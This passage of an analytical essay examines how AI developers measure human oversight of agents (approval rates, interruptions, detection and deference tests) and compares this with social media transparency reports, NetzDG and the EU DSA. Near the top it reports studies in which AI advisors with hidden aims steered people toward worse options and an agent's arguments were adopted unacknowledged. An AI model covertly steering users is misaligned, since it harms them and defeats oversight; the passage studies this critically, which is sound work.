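When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory wasn't the problem.

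This trial suggests that users' answers would be unreliable if a regulator surveyed them to fill the gaps in the logs. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, also concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisors had a hidden aim to steer people towards a worse option. Among the 233 participants, these advisors multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned advisor helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

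However, an analyst who deferred to the agent in Anthropic's trial could have thought hard about its argument before accepting it, since both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Working with the agent also had clear benefits. According to Ifeng's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 55% of those done without it. Yet KIberblick reports that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions, and it is hard to see how they could have weighed the options in those cases.

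The trial has limits. It used one task with synthetic data, the analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. The agent was also instructed to take a side. Even without that instruction, it wasn't neutral, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs in a separate check. If many analysts defer to the same model, its preferences could determine the outcome of many studies, and each acceptance would look ordinary in a log.

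For judgement calls, a company could measure deference instead of the detection rate. It would randomly vary which defensible option the agent favours and record how much users' choices shift with it. The company can't measure this from observational logs, because when a user and an agent agree, it can't tell what the user would have chosen alone.

### What the logs miss and what they overcount

The record of an approval is the same whether a programmer worked out what the command would do before clicking yes or clicked yes while reading email. Recording the time before each click would help a little, but a long pause could mean that the programmer was reading the command carefully or was away from the computer.

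Checking also happens before and after the prompt. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners described setting limits in advance, following the agent as it works, and reviewing the results afterwards. Their permission decisions depended partly on the environment the agent was running in. Someone who has confined an agent to a disposable copy of a project can sensibly approve almost everything. If a programmer tests the finished code in another program, or a colleague reviews it the next morning, the permission log does not record the check.

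Users who check an agent's code carefully don't always check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An approval log would therefore make many diligent code reviewers look careless. But reviewing the code wouldn't protect them from every bad approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code.

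Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Knowing the risks may not make people more careful, or the heaviest users of agents may come across more incidents.

These figures are self-reports from volunteers, with the weaknesses that the trial of 50 analysts exposed. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking evidence that code reviewers work differently from how they intend to. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

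Logs can also overcount oversight. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's labels in the February study sometimes showed human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only moderating someone's message.

Most of the errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in a large sample. If one in ten of the positive labels behind the 73% estimate were wrong, the true share of tool calls with a human in the loop would be about 66%, and if one in five were wrong, about 58%. The errors may also distort comparisons between simple and complex tasks. Moderating a message is fairly simple, so false positives could be more common among simple tasks. That would exaggerate the gap between the 87% human involvement Anthropic found on the simplest tasks and the 67% it found on highly complex ones.

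A classifier that labels chats can detect that a user asked for a source, but the user may never open it. Someone who types "are you sure?" after every answer would appear more careful than someone who silently compares each answer with a textbook.

Companies also use the word "interruption" differently. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption. These are cases where the tool interrupts the user, usually because its classifier has blocked an action, whereas Anthropic's study counts users interrupting the tool. Cursor's figure measures how often its product needs an answer from a person, but not how carefully people answer.

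### Do rising interruptions show active monitoring?

Anthropic would reply that approving prompts is only one way to supervise an agent. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. If that is right, a low detection rate on permission prompts matters less, because experienced users are monitoring the agent as it works instead.

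The reply is plausible, but a rising interruption rate doesn't establish it, because experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of a beginner's turns and 20% of an expert's, and that every interruption catches a mistake. The beginner who interrupts 5% of turns catches half the mistakes. The expert who interrupts 9% catches 45%, which is slightly worse. (The error rates are invented.)

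Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. This fits Anthropic's account, since people who watch the whole task may pay less attention to individual prompts, but it fits a general decline in attention equally well.

To confirm that users actively monitor the agent, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who give up after ten. Anthropic could then compare each person's interruptions before and after turning on auto-approve, on tasks of similar difficulty. Independent graders could mark the agent's errors in a sample of sessions, and Anthropic could report what share of them users stopped and how long they took. The delay matters because, under auto-approve, the agent may delete a file before anyone intervenes.

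A test with deliberately planted errors would give a clearer answer. In a safe environment, the agent could start doing something harmless but obviously outside its task while auto-approve is on. If experienced users noticed this more often than beginners, that would strongly support Anthropic's interpretation. If they noticed it less often, their more frequent interruptions would have some other cause.

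### Which kind of figure comes closest?

Test metrics come closest to measuring care because they are the only kind where someone knows beforehand what the user should catch. Conversation metrics are next best, since they can show that a user doubted an answer, but not whether the doubt was justified. Action metrics record what users did but not whether it was right, and settings metrics show even less.

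A published detection rate should appear with the share of safe requests that the same people refused, so that readers can tell whether those people recognised unsafe requests or just refused often. It should also be broken down by how many prompts people had already answered, since Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session. For judgement calls, the equivalent of a detection rate is a measure of deference like the one in the trial of 50 analysts.

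The main weakness of existing test metrics is that they come from artificial settings. A developer could reduce this weakness by running tests with consenting users in its live product, changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did. Users may check more carefully when they know that some prompts are fake, so even these tests would probably overstate how carefully they normally check.

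## What did social media companies' voluntary reports reveal and leave out?

For more than a decade, social media companies chose which figures to publish about their own conduct, as Anthropic does now. The earliest reports were mostly about governments. Google (2010) broke down governments' demands for user data and content removals by country, starting with the second half of 2009. Google planned to update the numbers every six months and said it believed greater transparency would lead to less censorship. It also reported how many removal demands it had refused, but not yet how many demands for user data it had refused.

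Figures on government demands did little to embarrass companies, since they mainly exposed the authorities making the demands. Such figures became common after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Bommasani and colleagues report that six companies published transparency reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015.

Companies later began publishing figures on how they enforced their own rules. The online marketplace Etsy published some in 2015, followed by YouTube in April 2018 and Facebook in May 2018. In *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, the Facebook executive Rosen (2018) presented data on six areas, including hate speech, spam and fake accounts, and said the company used the same data to measure its progress. EFF, a digital rights group, called the publication a "sea change".

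*How transparent are transparency reports* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) recounts that academics and human rights organisations issued the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2021 after consulting experts around the world. Under the Principles, companies should publish figures such as how many posts and accounts they acted on, how many users appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how many requests came from governments, and should break most of these figures down by country.

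### What the metrics counted

The simplest metric is the number of items a company acted on, whether by removing them, covering them with a warning or disabling an account. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech. Meta, Facebook's parent company, explains the counting rules in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). When Facebook deletes a post with four photos, it counts five items, one for the post and one for each photo, while Instagram would count the same post as one item. A rise in the total could mean that users posted more hate speech, that detection improved or that the company widened its rules, and the total doesn't measure how much the company missed.

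The proactive rate is the share of the content a platform acted on that it found before any user reported it:

proactive rate = items acted on that the platform found first ÷ all items acted on

For hate speech on Facebook, this rate was 38% in early 2018 and over 97% by 2021. Meta's way of assigning credit raises the rate slightly. If a user reports a whole Facebook page and a reviewer then finds hateful posts on it, Meta counts those posts as its own finds unless someone had reported them individually. In late 2021, the rate was 95.9% for hate speech but 58.8% for bullying, perhaps because software has trouble distinguishing insults from jokes between friends.

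Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by sampling views and having at least two people check each sampled item against its rules, with a third to settle disagreements. Because Meta samples views rather than posts, a post that a million people see counts for far more than one that hardly anybody sees.

YouTube has a similar metric, the violative view rate, which it announced in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. It is the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules. Google's *Transparency Report* says the rate excludes spam. According to Engadget's *YouTube says it's doing better at removing videos*, the rate was between 0.16% and 0.18% in late 2020, more than 70% lower than a few years earlier. YouTube combines all its other rules into this one number, whereas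 Facebook reports prevalence separately for each policy area, so readers can't use the two metrics to rank the platforms.

### Why 97% and 4% could both be true

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of the company's internal documents. In one, which CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes, Facebook's researchers estimated that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement on the platform. They added that Facebook was nevertheless the best in the world at this work.

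Press accounts differ on what the 3–5% measures. In the sentence CBS quotes, it is a share of hate speech itself, while Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes it as the share of hate speech views that came from posts Facebook's automated systems removed. Haugen told British legislators she wouldn't be surprised to find some variation between the documents. On either reading, the estimate is far below the 97% Facebook was publishing.

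The two figures have different denominators, so they don't contradict each other. In evidence recorded in UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Haugen explained to a parliamentary committee that Facebook divided what its software had caught by everything it took down. She wanted to know what share of all the hate speech on the platform Facebook took down.

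Suppose users post 100,000 pieces of hate speech in a month and Facebook removes 4,000 of them. Its software finds 3,880 of those, and users report the other 120. The proactive rate is 3,880 ÷ 4,000, or 97%. The share removed is 4,000 ÷ 100,000, or 4%. The table compares this month with two others in which the software performs equally well but Facebook treats users' reports differently. (All the counts are invented.)

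| | First case | Facebook ignores user reports | Facebook acts on 3,000 more user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after software found it | 3,880 | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user reported it | 120 | 0 | 3,120 |
| Total removed | 4,000 | 3,880 | 7,000 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 100% | 55% |
| Share of all hate speech removed | 4% | 3.9% | 7% |

Facebook's proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that it found before users reported it, would be 100% if the company ignored every user report. If Facebook acted on 3,000 more reports, the rate would fall to 55%, even though the company would be removing 75% more hate speech. The metric is useful for the narrower purpose of showing how much a company depends on users to find the content it removes. The rate at which users approve an AI's requests has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many dangerous requests there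 were to catch.

Even people who followed the subject closely misread the proactive rate. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, told Haugen that Facebook claimed to remove 97% of the hate speech it finds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. The share of what Facebook finds that it then removes would be a third fraction, which the proactive rate doesn't measure. Collins was leading the scrutiny of a bill to regulate these companies, so if he could confuse the fractions, busy readers of an AI developer's report probably would too.

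Facebook denied that it had misrepresented its progress. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that critics should look at prevalence instead. Facebook's systems could also show a post to fewer people when they suspected hate speech but weren't confident enough to delete it. Rosen defended the high threshold for automatic deletion because a lower one would remove more posts by people describing or condemning the hatred they had experienced.

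This is a reasonable defence of removing less, since a hateful post that almost nobody sees does less harm than one that spreads, but it is a weaker defence of the reporting. Rosen wrote that Facebook published prevalence because it used the same metric internally. But Facebook's researchers had also estimated the share of hate speech that the company acted on, and the public learned of that estimate only through a leak. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane thinks platforms withhold such estimates because nobody forces them to publish, and probably also because the numbers are bad.

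### What prevalence added

Prevalence was an improvement because a company has to look for the content it failed to remove to calculate it, and can't improve the figure by ignoring users' reports. Facebook had published prevalence for nudity since its first report, but didn't publish it for hate speech until November 2020. It first estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. The estimate had fallen to about 5 when Rosen answered the leaks and was 2 to 3 in the last quarter of 2021.

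A small average can still represent a great deal of hate speech. Fortune (2020) reports that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, calculated from Facebook's first estimate that users might view hate speech up to 10 billion times a week. Facebook replied that its metric gave a broad view of hate speech levels and that people should not draw conclusions from it about the average user's experience.

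An average also doesn't show who sees the content. The Anti-Defamation League objected that Facebook's algorithms could increase exposure for people already looking for hate speech, and Haugen raised the same problem with the British committee. If 0.05% of all views are of hate speech and 5% of users account for all of them, then 1% of what those users see is hate speech, assuming they view as much as everyone else. An average detection rate for AI users could mislead in the same way if most of them checked carefully and a small group accepted everything.

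Prevalence also depends on choices the company makes. Meta's estimate covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that produce more than 90% of views, and leaves out some languages. Haugen told the committee that most of the languages Facebook claimed to support got only a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English got, so a global figure could look good while some countries did badly. In a statement quoted by VideoNuze, YouTube warned that its violative view rate may rise temporarily after it bans a new kind of content, as it did with some conspiracy theories before the 2020 US election. Prevalence falls if people watch more content that doesn't break the rules, because the denominator is all views.

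For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be to sample the outputs or actions that users accepted and have qualified reviewers judge how many were wrong or harmful. Anthropic's grading of flagged sessions is a partial version of this. Facebook's prevalence figures suggest that a company can do such sampling every quarter on a very large service. Reviewers of AI outputs would often need more expertise, though, since judging a legal analysis is harder than recognising a slur.

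### The report Facebook held back

On 18 August 2021, Facebook published a report on the content that Americans had viewed most in the second quarter of that year. The most popular posts tended to be innocuous ones, such as recipes and pictures of cute animals. Two days later, The New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report on the first quarter and decided not to release it.

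According to emails described in Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, executives worried that the earlier report would make the company look bad. The report's most-viewed link was a news article with a headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nearly 54 million US users viewed it between January and March, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). Gizmodo gives that number as views, which could include several by the same user. The article was accurate and noted that nobody had found a connection between the vaccine and the death. Accounts that regularly cast doubt on vaccination had shared it.

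Facebook released the first-quarter report on 21 August, the day after the story appeared. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company had held the report back to make "key fixes to the system" first, and admitted to "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Stone's explanation and the emails can both be accurate, but people who read the August report could not have known that Facebook had skipped a less flattering quarter. If the law had fixed the first reporting period, Facebook would not have been free to skip that quarter.

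The episode also supports the case for publication. Once the figures were public, journalists could use the company's own count of the article's audience to trace how an accurate article had become material for anti-vaccine campaigns. The Anti-Defamation League's calculation also started from a number that Facebook had volunteered. Comparisons between companies put some pressure on them too. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Apple and WordPress publicised their high scores in an EFF ranking, and how Twitter revised its reports to follow guidance from outside groups.

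### What the auditors checked

Meta let outsiders examine its numbers more than most companies did. In 2018, a group of experts in measurement, statistics, law and economics reviewed its metrics, broadly agreed with its approach and recommended improvements. Meta promised an independent audit in August 2020. It did not choose an auditor, the accounting firm EY, until May 2021, and it published the result on 17 May 2022, according to updates to Sarang (2020), *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*.

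EY examined whether Meta's internal controls over preparing the report were effective at the end of 2021, and whether Meta had calculated that year's fourth-quarter metrics according to its own stated criteria. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, writes that Meta gave EY full access to the data it needed and to dozens of employees. EY concluded that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

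This is meaningful assurance that Meta hadn't invented its numbers or made gross errors in adding them up. But EY stated that it gave no opinion on Meta's policies, or on whether Meta had correctly identified, labelled and acted on rule-breaking content. It also cautioned that a different but acceptable way of measuring could produce materially different results.

The exclusion of labelling matters most for prevalence, which depends on what reviewers decide about each sampled view. If they recognised only half of the hate speech in the sample, the published prevalence would be about half the true figure, even if every later calculation were correct. EY also gave no opinion on whether the proactive rate was a sensible measure to publish. An auditor who had checked the 97% figure in the same way could have approved it while Facebook was leaving 96% of hate speech in place.

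Google also commissioned and paid for *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a statistical assessment by an outside expert, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meta paid for its own audit too, as is usual in corporate auditing, and each company chose the examiner and the question.

The figures EY examined include some evidence of Meta's mistakes. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook restored 293,000 pieces of content it had removed as hate speech, about 1.7% of the number it acted on. That percentage isn't an error rate, because Facebook doesn't discover every wrong removal. Appeals are also a poor guide to accuracy, as Meta itself warns. In the same quarter, Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of spam after users had appealed only 21,600 removals, so it must have found nearly all of those errors without an appeal. When Meta published EY's assessment,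 it promised to start reporting how accurate its decisions were.

### How far the reports fell short of the Principles

Urman and Makhortykh compared 13 reports from ten large companies with the numbers that the Santa Clara Principles call for. They used the latest reports available in November 2021 and checked newer ones up to August 2022. None of the 13 fully met the standard.

The reports covered government requests more fully than the companies' own decisions. Nearly every report gave the number of requests by country and how many the company had acted on. Only Snapchat gave the number of posts and accounts it had acted on in all the detail the Principles ask for. Apple and Amazon published nothing on content they removed on their own initiative. Eight of the reports, including those of Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn, didn't give the total number of appeals, and no report showed how often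 users had successfully appealed against removals that began with automated detection.

Reporting was weakest on the flags users send to alert a platform to bad content. No company disclosed how many flags came from bots, although people can abuse flagging to silence others. Six of the reports included no machine-readable data, so researchers comparing them would have had to copy out the figures by hand. Several large platforms, including Telegram and WeChat, published no report and so don't appear in the comparison.

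Urman and Makhortykh couldn't tell how companies had decided what to include. They conclude that the reports helped companies manage their image more than they served the public, and that the lack of common requirements made this easier. The pattern they found fits that conclusion, but some gaps may have more ordinary causes, such as systems that never recorded the data, and an outsider can't distinguish those from deliberate omissions.

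Full compliance with the Principles wouldn't have exposed Facebook's problem with hate speech either. The figures that Urman and Makhortykh take from them are counts of actions, appeals, requests and flags, and none is an estimate of how much rule-breaking content remains on a platform. Required figures for AI developers could have the same gap if they were only counts of approvals, rejections and interruptions, however detailed the breakdown.

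### How voluntary reporting changed

Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline since 2021 in new voluntary reporting from major platforms. The clearest case is Twitter, which became X after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In 2021 Haugen had told the British committee that Twitter was far more transparent than Facebook. Outsiders could analyse about a tenth of all public tweets, and she thought Twitter behaved better because it knew they were watching. By early 2024, X had stopped updating its transparency site. The digital rights organisation Access Now tracks these reports, and its *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025) records that X published a new one in September 2024 but removed all the reports that the previous owners had released since 2011. People could no longer use the company's own site to compare enforcement before and after the sale.

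Some of the largest companies cut back on voluntary reporting, but Access Now also found that smaller technology firms and companies in Africa, Asia and Latin America had started publishing reports.

Meta changed what outsiders could check and what its figures meant. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, the tool that journalists had used to see which accounts were sharing the vaccine article. In January 2025 it announced that it would stop searching automatically for less serious violations and would generally wait for a user to report them. That policy lowers the proactive rate for those rules even if the software works as well as before, so a reader could mistake the drop for a decline in the software's ability to find violations.

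By then, the largest platforms could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to report in Europe. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses the first reports on the common template that the EU requires under the DSA. The reports cover the second half of 2025, and Facebook, Instagram and X all had to file one.

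## What happened when the law made social media reports compulsory?

### Germany's complaint counts

Germany made social media reports compulsory in 2018, about five years before the EU did. In 2015, Facebook, Google and Twitter had promised to review and delete most illegal posts within 24 hours. A later check found deletion rates of 90% at YouTube, 39% at Facebook and 1% at Twitter, and the German government concluded that promises weren't enough. *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (Peukert, 2022) reviews the resulting law, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG).

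The reporting duty applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. They had to offer an easily recognisable way to complain about posts that broke any of 22 criminal provisions. They had to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal posts usually within seven days. Twice a year, they had to report how many complaints they received, why people complained, how long decisions took and how many posts they deleted. They had to publish the report in German, both in the Federal Gazette and on their own sites (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*).

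Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) lists 886 complaints for the first half of 2018, covering 1,704 pieces of content. YouTube and Twitter each handled hundreds of thousands every six months.

Facebook's number was so low because of where it put its complaint form. Someone who saw a hateful post could report it by clicking a link beside it, but Facebook treated that as a complaint under its own rules. To complain under NetzDG, the person had to find a form on a separate Help Center page, cite the relevant sections of the German Criminal Code, explain why the post was illegal and sign electronically. Facebook counted only complaints made through this form in its report. YouTube and Twitter also checked posts against their own rules first, but people used their NetzDG complaint tools heavily.

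The problem was hard to see from Facebook's other figures. The company deleted or blocked content after 218 of the 886 complaints, about 25%, which is close to the 28% average Peukert gives for NetzDG complaints.

In July 2019, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over the report. The office found that Facebook had understated the number of complaints and had given incomplete information about its staff's language skills (*Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law*, 2019). According to Peukert, the underlying objection was that Facebook had hidden the complaint form, so few complaints came through it, and had left out the far more numerous decisions made under its own rules. Facebook said it would contest the fine (CMS Law-Now, *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act*, 2019), and the case was still open in October 2021.

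Facebook's count stayed low for the next two half-years, at 1,048 and 1,050, then rose to 4,274 in the half-year after the fine. Perhaps more people were finding the form, but the total was still tiny compared with YouTube's and Twitter's. Peukert gives 1,704 as the number of complaints for early 2018, but in Facebook's report that is the number of pieces of content, so the later figures may also be counts of content rather than complaints.

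By June 2020, the office had opened 1,462 proceedings under NetzDG, most of them after users complained that a network had left a post up. Only the case about Facebook's report had led to a fine. The head of the office told the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that 32 of the proceedings concerned transparency reports and that fines could reach €50 million. Reporting breaches may have been easier to prove. To punish a network for leaving posts up, the office had to show that its whole procedure was failing, but it could check a report against the list of required contents. The government later proposed a reform, partly to make the reports more informative and easier to compare, according to the bill.

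### What the DSA requires

The DSA has since replaced most of NetzDG, and it requires much more. If TikTok's software removes a video, for example, Article 17 requires TikTok to send the uploader a statement of reasons, which must include what TikTok did, which law or rule it applied, and whether software found the video or made the decision. Under Article 24, TikTok must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. TikTok must then count the removal in its next transparency report.

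Three articles set out most of what goes into the reports:

| Article | Who must report | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Online intermediaries, except small firms | Orders from authorities, notices from users, moderation on the company's own initiative, complaints about decisions, and the accuracy and error rate of automated systems |
| 24 | Online platforms | Also disputes taken to outside bodies, suspended accounts and the number of active users |
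| 42 | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also the number, qualifications and languages of human moderators, the accuracy of automated systems in each EU language, and active users in each country |

The largest services must report every six months, and most others once a year. The reports must include the number of people who review content and how often their moderation software is right, which companies seldom disclosed voluntarily. They don't have to include prevalence, the estimate of how much rule-breaking content people still see.

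For the first two years, each company could largely choose its own layout, and researchers found the reports hard to compare. The European Commission responded with compulsory templates, which apply to data from 1 July 2025. They fix the format, content and reporting periods, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). They also specify what "accuracy" covers, requiring three separate measures of how well a company's software classifies content, both overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

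### Two records of the same decisions

Trujillo and colleagues compared eight platforms' first reports on the new templates with the statements of reasons in the database. The comparison covered the second half of 2025, when those platforms filed 630 million statements. A platform's report and its statements should describe the same decisions, so the totals should roughly agree.

The table shows two kinds of action. Platforms took own-initiative actions under their own terms, without a legal notice from outside. They took actions on user notices after receiving a report of illegal content through the channel that Article 16 of the DSA requires.

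| Platform | Own initiative, report | Own initiative, database | User notices, report | User notices, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million | 89,275 | 81,599 |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million | 484 | 24,570 |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million | 1,362 | 335 |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
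| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| X | 20.87 million | none | 388,095 | none |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 29.95 million | 0.17 million | 418,761 | 210,933 |

For own-initiative actions, the totals in Facebook's, Instagram's and Pinterest's reports were within about 10% of those in the database. YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it filed in the database. TikTok had the largest absolute difference, almost 90 million actions, though its two figures were proportionally closer than YouTube's. For user notices, Snapchat filed nearly 600 times as many actions in the database as it included in its report.

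Platforms may classify the same actions differently in the database and in their reports, but that can't explain most of the gap. Snapchat, for example, may count a removal prompted by a user's report as a response to a legal notice in the database and as its own initiative in its report. But it filed only 2.45 million statements of all kinds, against 19.79 million own-initiative actions in its report. YouTube filed about 52 million statements, of which 49 million were for own-initiative actions on ads. That leaves about 3 million for everything else, a tenth of the own-initiative actions it reported.

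Platforms may have lawfully omitted some of the missing statements. The DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of spam, and platforms remove enormous amounts of spam. Companies may also count differently in the database and in their reports, for instance by filing one statement for a banned account but reporting every video removed with it. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which of these explanations is right, or whether the report or the database is more accurate. Their method also wouldn't detect an action that a platform left out of both.

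X is a special case because it files statements only about illegal content. It filed about 220,000 in the half-year and labelled almost all of them as concerning synthetic media, meaning content generated or altered by a computer. X also recorded that it made practically every decision without automation and on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. They suspect that separate teams produce X's database entries and its transparency report, which was much more detailed and consistent than the entries.

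Readers can also learn little from the reports about how much illegal content platforms find on their own, because most platforms check posts against their own terms first. They count a post that breaks both the terms and the law only as a breach of the terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest say so openly, and X states that when it acts on its own initiative, it never does so on grounds of illegality. The database has a field for content that breaks both the terms and the law, but only Snapchat used it systematically, in 28.9% of cases.

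### How YouTube's software can be 98.9% accurate and miss almost everything

The templates require three measures of automated moderation:

accuracy = items classified correctly ÷ all items

precision = flagged items that break the rules ÷ all flagged items

recall = flagged items that break the rules ÷ all items that break the rules

Recall is the software's detection rate. For user content, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.92%, precision of 86.35% and recall of 0.15%. All three can be correct if few items break the rules. If they describe the same set of items, they imply that about 1.1% of those items broke the rules. For 10 million items, that gives:

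| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 162 | 26 |
| Software doesn't flag it | 107,978 | 9,891,834 |

The software misses nearly 108,000 items that it should have flagged. But it is right about almost 9.9 million harmless ones, and those account for most of the accuracy figure. If it flagged nothing, its accuracy would still be 98.92%.

YouTube's recall probably doesn't mean that 99.85% of rule-breaking videos stay online. Staff and users find some of what the software misses, and YouTube may have calculated recall on an unusual set of items. It reported recall of 99.96% for ads. Trujillo and colleagues note that a gap this large makes it unclear what the figures mean and whether they can be compared.

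The platforms also rank differently depending on the measure. Snapchat reported the lowest accuracy of the eight, at 84%, but the second-highest recall, at 95%. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, but its software caught only 52% of the items it should have. Articles 15 and 42 alone might have let a company that wanted to look good publish only its accuracy. The weaker figures came out because the template also required companies to report recall.

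### What outsiders could now find

The common templates let Trujillo and colleagues run the same program over most of the files and check them against the database. Earlier cross-checks had taken manual work. The mandate also produced information from companies that had been disclosing less, such as X, which now has to file a report every six months.

The common files exposed errors that outsiders could see. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Even when Trujillo and colleagues added businesses and foreign tourists to the population, YouTube's figure was 65% above the total. Google, which owns YouTube, wrote in the same report that a country's figure should generally not exceed its population plus its businesses. It blamed the excess on unclear guidance and difficulty recognising one person on several devices, although the published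 numbers were for signed-in users. User numbers matter because they determine which services face the DSA's strictest rules.

The figures on human moderators had problems too. X listed slightly more English-proficient moderators than moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they did. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content and gave figures by country instead.

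Companies' reports also contradicted their statements in the database about how much human judgement went into moderation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, but neither marked any statement as fully automated. Pinterest's report described very high levels of full automation, but 99% of its statements recorded human detection and a partly automated decision.

The DSA requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay", but some arrived late. LinkedIn filed on or close to the day of the decision, while half of X's statements arrived more than 30.9 days after it. X filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and TikTok filed nothing on 36.

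Trujillo and colleagues found no platform adequate on every aspect of reporting they assessed. Still, the better results show that accurate reporting is feasible at this scale. YouTube's two counts of own-initiative actions on ads, 48.98 million and 48.25 million, differed by about 1.5%. The company can evidently keep two records consistent, though it didn't for videos and comments.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report before publication. These checks would cost little and would catch a wrong language code or a subtotal larger than its total. They wouldn't resolve disagreements over what "automated" or "own initiative" means, so the European Commission would have to write clearer definitions. On 2 December 2026, about three years after the database opened, the Commission was still discussing these inconsistencies and the quality of the data with platforms and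 national regulators. According to the Commission, the participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

### Has anyone paid for a bad report?

The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest services, and national authorities supervise the rest. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission can ask for information, open an investigation, publish preliminary findings and finally decide that a company has broken the law. It can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments before the final decision.

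The European Commission (2026) had listed three fines by early November 2026, none of them for an inaccurate transparency report or missing statements of reasons.

X received the first fine, €120 million, in December 2025, almost two years after the investigation opened. This was a transparency case, but it concerned the misleading design of X's paid blue checkmarks, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government says it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

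The two larger fines went to online shops. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, after finding that the company's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service. Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July for failing to police the sale of unsafe or illegal products.

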